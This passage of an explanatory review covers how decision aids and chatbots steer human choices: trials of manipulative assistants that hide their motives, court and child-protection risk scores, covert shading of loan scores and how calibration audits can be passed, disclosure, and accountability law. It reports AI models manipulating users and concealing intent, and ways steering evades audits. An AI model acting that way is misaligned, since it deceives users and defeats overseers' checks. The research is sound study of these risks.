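In Sabour and colleagues' trial, most people rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. Among those who discussed financial problems, 13% of people with the basic manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of people whose assistant had the list of tactics. No one mentioned such signs in the neutral assistant. More people may have noticed a hidden motive, since the researchers didn't ask about it.

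In a study by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of people reported any bias after talking to the openly persuasive chatbot, and this fell to 15% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less effective. Open persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 points over the neutral chatbot, while hidden persuasion raised it by 14. To avoid notice, the models dropped many of the tactics that worked, such as tailoring the pitch to the reader and describing the unsponsored books without enthusiasm.

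Telling people about the promotion did little to protect them. With a warning and labels, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant. The labelled and concealed versions ran about two weeks after the others, so these comparisons are slightly less reliable than those within one round.

A more detailed disclosure seems to have worked better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted one of Shen and colleagues' harmful assistants and tested it on 488 people. After the assistant's third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, the screen tagged manipulative replies, and people could click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it. This group's beliefs moved 78% less in the assistant's direction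 than those of people who saw no disclosures.

People who see a "Sponsored" label learn that a seller has an interest, while these disclosures showed how each reply served that interest. This may explain the difference between the two results, but the experiments also measured different things. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate a belief just after they had read on screen that someone was manipulating it, and some may have been reluctant to admit changing their minds. The disclosures also drew on the assistant's own record of its tactics, which an ordinary user would not have.

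Noticing an attempt at influence and resisting it are separate outcomes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that measures both. Each participant sees 28 replies from an assistant, 10 of which contain scripted "dark patterns" (tricks that push people towards a choice). The researchers record whether people flag these replies and whether they follow the assistant's recommendation anyway.

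### How much can a recommendation do by itself?

The newer experiments confirm that a system with a hidden aim can change what people choose, including when the choice is real. The largest effects came from systems that conversed with people, used personal data or controlled rewards. When the system only put the favored books first, people's choices barely changed. This result does not establish a general limit, because the neutral chatbot did not adapt its recommendations to how people respond. Overstated confidence and selective timing did change people's answers, without any argument.

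There is some evidence that adjusting advice to human error can correct that error, but it is limited. In the successful cases, the designer wanted people to be right and had advice or target decisions that were more accurate than people on their own. The tasks also had known answers, so the researchers could check that accuracy had improved. A bank can't check this for the applicants it turned down, because it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid.

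The people who received overstated confidence or altered explanations also didn't know about the changes. An officer who knows how the advice was adjusted can undo the adjustment, so the experiments don't show whether it would still work if designers had to disclose it.

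## How far do deployed decision aids move professionals?

The participants in those experiments had little to lose from a bad decision, but a judge who releases someone, or a social worker who leaves a child at home, may be held responsible for what happens next. Researchers have studied decision aids in such settings mostly in two ways. Some show the aid to professionals in randomly chosen cases and compare those decisions with decisions made without it. Others compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, where the recommendation changes but the people in the cases are nearly alike.

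### One risk score in two court systems

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. It uses age and criminal history to rate a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as releasing the person on a promise to return or requiring cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out of jail.

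*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomized trial of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court clerks gave the judge the score only if the case number was even. In 1,891 first arrests, the score made almost no difference to how often the judge accepted a promise to return (74.8% of people without the score and 74.4% with it).

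The average hides two opposite shifts. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, using a slightly updated version of the same data. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Cash bail, judge without the score | Cash bail, judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to return | 14.9% | 11.4% |
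| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge became more lenient where the recommendation was lenient and stricter where it was strict, and the two changes cancelled out. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. This difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

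Something similar may have happened between men and women. In the original data, the rate of cash bail fell from 20.9% to 16.2% for women and rose from 26.4% to 28.2% for men. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call their evidence of a gender difference only suggestive.

A second, larger trial of the PSA covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Triage Score* that these judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release without bail, judges who hadn't seen the recommendation granted it in only 20% of cases, compared with 28% for judges who had. When it recommended against release, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference. Across all cases, judges' decisions differed from the recommendation 57.7% of the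 time when they hadn't seen it and 51.7% when they had.

Once judges saw the recommendation, 19% of the disagreements disappeared in Dane County (5.6 out of 30.1) and 10% in Utah (6.0 out of 57.7). Full control would mean 100%. These are net figures, because some judges may have moved away from the recommendation while others moved towards it.

A net figure of 10%, like an average weight of advice, can hide large differences between people. It could come from every judge switching in a tenth of disagreements, or from one judge in ten always switching. In the second case, a designer would already have full control over a few judges and none over the rest. The Dane County trial can't distinguish between these cases because it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in a study of child protection discussed below.

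### More influence without more accuracy

The Dane County judge followed the recommendations more often after seeing them, but didn't make better decisions. Nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have come to court without it. But random assignment made the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share of each would have missed court if released, and the judge's decisions can be compared by looking only at the people released on a promise. Of these, 218 later missed court and 487 did not when the judge had no score, compared with 221 and 484 when the judge saw one.

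Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that relying on the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for missed court dates and violent crimes, so following such a score more often would not obviously improve decisions.

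A less accurate adviser can still help if people take its advice in the right cases. With a yes-or-no decision, each switch turns either a mistake into a correct decision or a correct decision into a mistake. If people switch in a share *s* of all cases, and the advice is right in a share *r* of those switches, then

change in accuracy = *s* × (2*r* − 1)

Accuracy doesn't change if the advice is right in half of the switches. If it is right in 60% of them, an *s* of 5.6% raises accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, which is too little for a trial of 1,891 cases to detect. The Dane County result therefore rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

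The error rate also treats needless bail and a missed court date as equally bad. Imai and colleagues varied these weights in the Utah data and found that the score generally looked better the more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, because the score made judges more lenient. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if a judge releases someone without bail, so it can't separate people whom bail would keep out of trouble from people who would be rearrested either way.

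Virginia's experience with sentencing was similar. The state abolished parole in the 1990s and, according to *Assessing Risk*, adopted a risk score to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk assessment but also systematically departed from its recommendations, which suggests that they had other goals. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones.

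Judges who override a score may know something it leaves out, or they may be making mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than they would have at random. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge was more accurate than the score. Neither result can stand for courts in general, because whether giving a score more influence would improve decisions depends on the score and the judge.

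### Information or cover?

A judge may follow a recommendation because it contains information, but also because a mistaken decision is easier to defend if it matched the recommendation.

The effects of a score and a recommendation are hard to separate because most courts introduce them together, but Kentucky introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout this period, the state rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and officials could give judges the rating by phone. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release from low- or moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

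Albright's model compares what each option could cost the judge in reputation. The judge releases a defendant without money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct < P(detention) × cost of detention

Misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date after release, and P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail. Suppose P(detention) is 0.6, and the judge loses 1 point for each detention and 5 for each case of misconduct. The judge then releases defendants without payment if their chance of misconduct is below 0.12. If the recommendation reduces the judge's blame for misconduct, so that the loss falls to 3 points, the threshold rises to 0.20. A defendant with a 0.15 chance of misconduct has to pay before the law takes effect but not afterwards, even though the judge's estimate of that chance hasn't changed.

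The law gave judges no new information about defendants, yet the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants. This suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges. Judges still went against the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. By the measure used for the PSA, disagreement fell by 15 of 69 percentage points, or 22%.

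Albright also looked at defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because of the label "moderate". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate just above the line.

Part of this effect could still come from the risk rating rather than the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the rating, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated how many had by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. After the law, defendants just below that line were 9.9 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, a gap 2.0 points larger than before. If that increase came from judges who had started to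 use the ratings, judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. Applying the same proportion to the upper line lowers the estimate from 6.2 points to no less than 4.6, which is consistent with Albright's conclusion that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

Another test used people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A "low risk" rating gives a judge no new information about these people, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points.

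These results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that it influenced them by protecting them from blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, which takes a little effort. On the Minneapolis Fed's page for the paper, Albright states the conclusion more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

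*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges who face reelection are much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that they return to normal shortly afterwards. The recommendation is no more informative in those weeks, but ignoring it is riskier for the judge. Here again, following the advice more closely brought little visible benefit, since the rate of misconduct barely changed.

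### What cover does to the theory

In the persuasion models discussed earlier, advice changes only beliefs. In the bank example, the officer had a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.60, so the bank could get at most 41.7% of applicants approved. Suppose approving a green file also protects the officer from blame, so the officer accepts green applicants with a 0.50 chance of repaying. The limit rises to 0.25 divided by 0.50, or 50%. If the protection is strong enough to lower the threshold to 0.25, the bank can get every loan approved by marking every file green, even though the mark then contains no information.

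In a cheap-talk game, a loan officer can ignore untrustworthy advice without penalty. But an officer who will be blamed if a borrower with a red file defaults may deny the loan to avoid blame, even while believing that the red mark is meaningless.

The simpler model, in which a person reacts in a fixed way, is less affected, because a designer who knows which decision a recommendation leads to doesn't need to know why. But an estimate of that response from past records holds only while following the recommendation still protects people from blame. If a bank began to hold officers fully responsible for defaults on files marked green, they might respond less to the mark, and the old estimate would be wrong.

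Designers can also influence professionals by choosing the cutoff score for a recommendation. Kentucky's risk scale ran from 0 to 24, and the law recommended release without money bail for every score below 14. This covered 90% of cases, while judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants on such terms. A cutoff of about 4 would have matched the judges' existing rate. The same predictions could therefore have supported a much stricter policy, and choosing between the two was a value judgment.

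### Child protection

An aid can also change decisions without moving them towards its own score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 cases at an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers, from a pool of about 170, met to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They had a few minutes for each report and investigated about 30%. For a random set of families, the teams could choose to consult a tool that rated a child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases.

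Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. But teams with the tool did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. A researcher who measured the tool's influence only by agreement with its scores would have concluded that it did little.

Grimon and Mills found that investigations had instead shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm. This may be because teams with the tool paid more attention to facts that its score left out, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The tool summarized the family's history, so workers may have spent less time searching for it and had more time for the new allegation. The gains were largest in complicated cases. This explanation is inferred from the teams' written notes, whereas the fall in injuries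 comes directly from the randomized comparison.

In Xu and Dean's terms, the tool seems to have changed which facts the workers used, as well as giving them a number to react to. Xu and Dean's model holds those facts fixed, so it would not capture this kind of influence, and a designer who relied on it would predict the workers' decisions badly.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, describe a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services. Their decisions changed little for children with lower scores. Later reports of maltreatment fell. An average over all the children would have understated the effect on the small highest-risk group.

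Both trials found benefits, unlike the trial in Dane County. Grimon and Mills suggest that the benefits in their trial came partly from workers having information the algorithm lacked, knowing what went into the score and discussing each case in a group. They also estimate that workers with the tool probably did better than the agency would have done by letting the algorithm decide alone or by making investigation compulsory above a certain score. These estimates rest on more assumptions than the trial results, since no family's case was decided in either of these ways.

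### Medicine

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found no gain from giving clinicians machine-learning recommendations in an antidepressant experiment. According to Xu and Dean, the clinicians did significantly worse than the system alone, whether or not they had its recommendations. They could therefore have done better by following the system more closely, whereas the Dane County judge would have been less accurate if he had followed the PSA every time. A trial that finds no improvement on average can't by itself show whether people ignored good advice or rightly ignored poor advice.

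Most randomized evidence on decision aids now comes from medicine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Recent tools help clinicians plan stroke care, find patients who qualify for clinical trials, and work through possible diagnoses with general-purpose language models. Wang and Baiocchi stress that such tools affect patients only through what the clinician does. If an alert doesn't affect patients' health, the prediction behind it may still be good, and the problem may be how or when the alert appears.

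### Habit and spillover between cases

Professionals' response to an aid can change with repeated use. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the sentencing score less over time. Others may come to rely on an aid too much, or learn from it and decide differently even when it isn't there. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with such changes.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of an aid at a given point in time:

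- **Immediate effect.** The difference between using the aid for the first time and never having had it.
- **Habituation effect.** The difference between using the aid after having had it for every earlier case and using it for the first time.
- **Global effect.** The difference between always having the aid and never having it, which equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- **Skilling effect.** The difference between losing the aid after long use and never having had it.

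An agency deciding whether to adopt an aid usually wants to know its global effect. But many trials switch the aid on and off at random from case to case, so the same person makes both aided and unaided decisions. What they learn in one case can affect their decision in the next.

The following invented figures, given as correct decisions out of 100, show how much this can matter. The last row assumes a person who has the aid in half of their cases changes half as much as one who always has it.

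| | Learns from the aid | Tires of its alerts | Loses skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uses it for the first time | 74 | 78 | 74 |
| Uses it after long practice | 82 | 71 | 74 |
| Loses it after long practice | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| Global effect | +12 | +1 | +4 |
| Effect in a case-by-case trial | +4 | +4.5 | +8 |

In the first column, the trial measures only a third of the benefit, because the person also improves on the unaided cases. In the second, the trial overstates the benefit, because people who see fewer alerts tire of them less. In the third, the aid looks twice as useful as it is, because the unaided decisions it is compared with have become worse.

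The Dane County trial alternated in this way, and the Utah judges also decided some cases with the score and others without it. Imai and colleagues assumed that seeing the score in one case did not affect the judge's decision in another, and a statistical test found no sign that it did. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. If the judge learned from the score and used what he or she learned in the half of the cases without it, the difference of 5.6 points understates the score's influence.

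Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, simulated several judges using the Dane County data. The experiment's design and the simulated judges' biases both changed the estimated effect of the score. The simulations show how far an estimate can move under assumed habits, but they can't identify the habits the real judge had.

Kentucky's reform largely avoids the mixing, because it introduced the recommendation for all judges on the same day. But the same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to leave those cases out.

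Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomizes professionals instead of cases. Some always have the aid, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Comparing these groups separates the four effects. But such a trial gives less precise estimates and needs many decision-makers, so it could not have worked with a single judge.

### Plain advice and tailored advice

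In the court studies, at most about a fifth of the disagreements disappeared when judges saw a recommendation. These studies measure the effect of plain advice, because the PSA uses the same scoring formula in every jurisdiction and doesn't adapt to the judge who reads it. They therefore don't establish that professionals are hard to steer. Few deployed aids are known to be optimized to steer the person using them.

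A designer can have full control over an officer who responds only weakly to plain advice. The earlier comparison of averaging in log odds and in probabilities showed that two officers can react almost identically to moderate recommendations, even though extreme ones would give a designer full control over only one of them. Researchers can't use field data to distinguish the two officers unless the aid sometimes shows extreme numbers. The PSA can't show extreme numbers because it scores its main risks on only six levels and gives its recommendations in a few categories.

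The laboratory studies of overstated confidence and selective timing suggest that tailoring can increase influence, but their participants were not professionals with reputations to protect. Kentucky's cutoff is closer to a field test because the legislature set it far from what judges were already doing, but it did so openly and applied the same rule to every judge. A system that tailored its recommendations to each judge's habits could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the judges noticed.

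## Can hidden steering be detected, and who answers for it?

When a bank secretly skews its recommendations and a loan officer turns down a good applicant as a result, the officer is still the one who signed the refusal. Xu and Dean warn about this kind of accountability laundering and suggest that their limits on influence help show how much people should worry about it.

### Do the limits apply to covert steering?

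The limit on steering wary officers depends on their knowing about the conflict, so it offers little reassurance about covert steering. Xu and Dean worry about an algorithm that passes for an ordinary decision aid. Officers have no reason to suspect it, so they keep reacting by habit. In slides for a March 2023 talk, Xu and Dean called it "fairly easy" for an algorithm to go from aiding decisions to controlling them.

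An officer whose habits allow only a limited range of decisions has some protection from steering, even without suspecting it. The protection is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, where the bank only has to move the officer past a cutoff.

Even suspicious people may not protect themselves. Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment knew the sender's aims but still followed messages they should have ignored. An officer who expects blame for departing from the advice may also follow it without believing it. The limits are therefore most reassuring when the conflict is open and the officer is free to ignore the algorithm. If the steering is hidden, protection depends on whether somebody can detect it.

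### What an audit can find

Officers would have difficulty detecting hidden steering themselves. Each sees only their own screen, and Li and Yin's participants rated manipulated explanations about the same as ordinary ones. Xu and Dean leave the question of how a decision-maker might detect manipulation to future work.

An auditor with the records of many loans can do more. The simplest test is for calibration. The auditor groups files by the number on the screen and compares that number with the share of borrowers who repaid. If the bank shows the cautious officer 0.94 for applicants whose real probability of repaying is 0.8, the auditor would expect 6 defaults in 100 such loans but find about 20. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

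Shading can pass this test if it goes in opposite directions for different people. Suppose officers double the odds of repayment they see for women and halve those they see for men, and the bank cancels this by halving the odds it shows for women and doubling them for men. A woman with a 0.67 chance of repaying and a man with a 0.33 chance then both appear as 0.50. If the 0.50 group has equal numbers of such women and men, half of them repay, and the number looks accurate. The auditor has to check women and men separately to see the problem.

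A bank may also tailor its numbers to each officer. To test for this, an auditor can submit the same file under different officers' accounts. An honest system would show every officer the same number, such as 0.80, while a system that adjusts for individual habits might show 0.94 to a cautious officer and 0.80 to one who accepts the numbers as shown. This test doesn't need repayment records, but it finds nothing if the bank distorts the numbers in the same way for everyone.

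The most direct check is to compare the number on the screen with the algorithm's own best estimate, which requires access to the bank's software. Even with access, this check may fail, because a designer can train an algorithm from the start to produce the numbers that best serve the designer, so that it never stores a best estimate.

### Steering with accurate numbers

A designer who commits to a persuasion rule can steer decisions without showing false numbers. In the earlier loan example, a score of 0.60 shown for the applicants marked green would be perfectly calibrated, even though the bank chose that group so that its score would just reach the officer's threshold.

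Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 0.3 chance of a positive outcome and the other with a 0.9 chance. An algorithm that reports 0.3 and 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 0.6, the average. If these are loan applicants and the officer approves anyone with a score of at least 0.6, half are approved with the first algorithm and all with the second.

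An auditor can notice that the second algorithm leaves out information. Its average squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the first. But designers have innocent reasons to use broad categories, such as simplicity or a lack of data. A cutoff that puts a group's average exactly at the officers' threshold is suspicious but doesn't prove intent.

Auditors must also tolerate some error, because even an algorithm designed without any intent to steer is never perfectly calibrated on a finite set of files. Feng and Tang study what a designer can do with that tolerance. They measure calibration error as the average gap between the number shown and the true rate for files with that number, and assume that people trust any algorithm whose error stays within a set limit, ε.

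In the loan example, every approved file has to show at least 0.60. If the officer approves a share *a* of applicants, the numbers on the screen average at least 0.60*a*. The true repayment rate is 0.25, and the average can exceed it by at most ε, so

*a* ≤ (0.25 + ε) / 0.60

With no tolerance, the limit is 41.7%, as before. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bank can get half of all applicants approved by showing 0.60 for 300 repayers and 300 defaulters. Only half of this group repays, so 0.60 is too high by 0.10, but the group is only half of all applicants, which keeps the average error within the tolerance.

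Feng and Tang prove that when the designer cares only about the person's response, an optimal algorithm exaggerates at the top and bottom of the scale and stays accurate in the middle. They point out that ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern. An auditor who finds it therefore can't tell whether the designer was steering people or had trained an overconfident model.

A stricter audit doesn't always help the person who receives the advice. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the person does better when the designer has some room for error than when the numbers must be perfectly calibrated. In the loan example, though, room for error hurts the officer, who approves applicants with a 0.50 chance despite requiring 0.60.

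Calibration audits can also make steering easier. An officer who distrusts the bank ignores its marks and approves no one. If a regulator certifies that 60% of applicants marked 0.60 repay, the officer can safely rely on the mark, and the bank gets its 41.7% approval rate. Feng and Tang describe calibration as a weaker form of commitment because it doesn't require the designer to announce a rule or the person to understand one.

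A more demanding test is decision calibration, which requires an algorithm's predictions to be right on average among all the cases in which its advice leads a person to take a given action, such as approving a loan. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives a method for learning, from past data, the algorithm that best serves the sender among those that pass this test. Passing it therefore doesn't show that an algorithm serves the person who uses it.

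### Missing outcomes

Calibration tests compare predictions with outcomes, but a lender has no repayment record for people it refused. Suppose a bank wants to avoid lending in one district, so it shows its loan officers a 0.40 chance of repayment for applicants there whose real chance is 0.80. An officer who requires at least 0.60 denies them all, which leaves no repayment data to show that the prediction was false. If a prediction is too high, the officer approves loans that shouldn't have been made, and unexpected defaults soon reveal the error. An audit of repayments therefore detects steering that costs the lender money more easily than steering that harms applicants.

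The bank could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. In a sample of 50 applicants whose displayed chance of repaying was 0.40, about 20 would repay if that number was accurate and about 40 if their real chance was 0.80. But if the number was accurate, the bank would take on about 30 defaults by running the test. An auditor could instead look at how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those who found another lender may have been more likely to repay than the rest.

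The table shows what an auditor would find using three tests. Except where stated, it assumes that the auditor has complete outcome data and that the designer used one rule for all officers.

| Form of steering | Calibration overall | Calibration by group | Same file, different officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shading for everyone | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Opposite shading for two groups | Can pass | Fails | Passes |
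| Shading tailored to each officer | Usually fails | Usually fails | Fails |
| Accurate numbers for groups chosen to persuade | Passes | Can pass | Passes |
| Honest scores that appear only when they favour the bank | Can pass | Can pass | Can fail |

To catch the last kind of steering, an auditor has to know which scores the officer didn't see.

### Does disclosure solve the problem?

Requiring the bank to tell officers how the algorithm works may give the designer a new form of influence, because people can only be persuaded by a rule they understand. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) analyzes this for an online platform that earns more from one product than from another. The platform knows which product suits each customer and decides which one the customer sees first.

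Suppose the less profitable product is familiar and worth 0.6 to everyone. The more profitable one is new, and worth 1 to customers it suits and 0 to the rest. Customers can't tell from the product page whether it suits them. 30% of customers always buy whatever they see first. The others can also look at the second product, which takes time and effort worth 0.1.

If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by always showing the new product first. Its position then carries no information. If customers understand the algorithm, the platform can make the position informative, and it chooses the information that sells the most:

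| Chance that the new product suits a customer | Algorithm | New product's share of sales | Average payoff, those who buy what they see first | Average payoff, those who can search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Secret | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | Known | 80% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | Secret | 30% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Known | 36% | 0.09 | 0.51 |

When the chance that the new product suits a customer is 0.4, the platform shows it first to every customer it suits and to two thirds of the others. Seeing the new product first then makes customers just confident enough to buy it without searching, and everyone is better off. When the chance is 0.1, the platform shows the familiar product first to every customer the new one suits and to a few others, so that customers who can search see a reason to look further. Customers who buy whatever they see first then get the wrong product more often.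 Boleslavsky and colleagues show that some customers who can search may also lose, depending on how much they can learn from the product page.

This platform controls what people see first, which is more than a recommendation. Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider a platform that can send a separate recommendation. Customers who understand how the platform produces it learn something from it, but they end up no better off than with a secret algorithm that always puts the profitable product first. This version is closer to a decision aid and resembles the loan example, in which an officer who knows the bank's persuasion rule gains nothing from the advice.

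The case for disclosure is stronger if the alternative is deception. The officer gains 2 points from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default. If the screen falsely shows 0.60 for all 1,200 applicants and the officer believes it, the officer approves everyone and loses 2,100 points. Under a known persuasion rule, the officer at least breaks even. The platform model doesn't include this benefit of disclosure, because its customers are never systematically fooled in equilibrium, even when the algorithm is secret.

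Disclosure can help applicants and regulators as well as the officer. An applicant can't challenge a cutoff that nobody outside the bank knows about, and a regulator can't judge whether it is reasonable.

The benefit of disclosure depends on what the bank has to reveal. A notice that the bank has an interest in the decision may do little, as with the "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop. If the bank reveals a formula that turns each estimate into a different reported number, officers can work backwards to the original estimate. Revealing a persuasion rule doesn't let them recover the information the bank left out. For that, the bank would have to show its best estimate for each file.

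### Can good intentions justify it?

The best argument for steering is that it can protect the people whom the decisions affect. In Xu and Dean's pretrial example, the algorithm adjusts its numbers so that a judge who is more lenient to women treats a man and a woman alike. The man has a strong interest in equal treatment, and if an honest number would leave him worse off because of the judge's bias, the judge's right to one may seem less important.

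But a court could protect the defendant in other ways, such as showing judges their own records, reviewing their decisions or taking some decisions away from them. These methods let judges respond, which matters because the designer may be wrong about the ideal decision. A judge may have information about these defendants that the algorithm lacks. Supporters of steering can reply that training and appeals are slow or may not work, and that the delay harms defendants.

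One objection to steering is that it deceives the decision-maker. The deception is less serious if the officer only misreads numbers and agrees in advance to a display that compensates, much as someone might set their own watch five minutes fast. An officer whose goals differ from the bank's would be unlikely to agree. Consent is therefore a practical way to distinguish correcting a misreading from imposing the designer's preferences, as long as officers know what they are agreeing to.

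Steering may also weaken people's judgment. An officer who sees 0.94 for years, while one borrower in five defaults, gets a false idea of what 94% means. The false number can also mislead a colleague who reads the same file and doesn't know to discount it. A supporter of steering could answer that the officer's judgment may not be very good to begin with, given the mistakes Rambachan found among New York City judges. The bank could also keep the unadjusted estimate in the file and show the adjusted number only on the officer's screen.

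The objection about accountability is harder to answer. An applicant who asks for reasons gets them from an officer who doesn't know why the screen showed what it did. The bank could record both numbers, give the reason for the difference and accept responsibility for the result. But then the steering would not be secret, and an officer who wanted something different could correct for it.

### Blame and human oversight

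Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

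Those were accidents, whereas accountability laundering would put a person in the same position after the designer got exactly the decision it wanted. The loan officer would also look more responsible than a control-room operator, because the bank could truthfully say the officer had the final word on every loan.

Ben Green, who ran the lending and pretrial experiment with Chen, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review.

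This approach has an advantage against hidden steering because it doesn't rely on the person being steered to discover it. But the evidence would have to cover the designer's aims as well as the algorithm's accuracy, because a persuasion rule could pass a review of accuracy alone.

### When a score counts as a decision

European law has begun to look beyond the person who formally makes a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

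Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Scoring is then lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

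The court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The borrower could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. Treating the score as a decision makes the agency answerable for it, which addresses one form of accountability laundering.

The ruling depends on how closely lenders follow the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasizes that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A recommendation that officers often override would probably not qualify. But lenders might have refused the same people without the score, while a shaded recommendation might change only a few close decisions. The court's test could therefore miss a shaded recommendation that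 changes some decisions, even though it covers an honest score that may change none.

The case also involved two separate companies. If a bank uses its own model, it has the information the borrower needs, so the gap is smaller. The dispute would then be about whether the officer's role was substantial enough that the decision wasn't "solely" automated.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI rules changed in July 2026.

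### What the AI Act would reach

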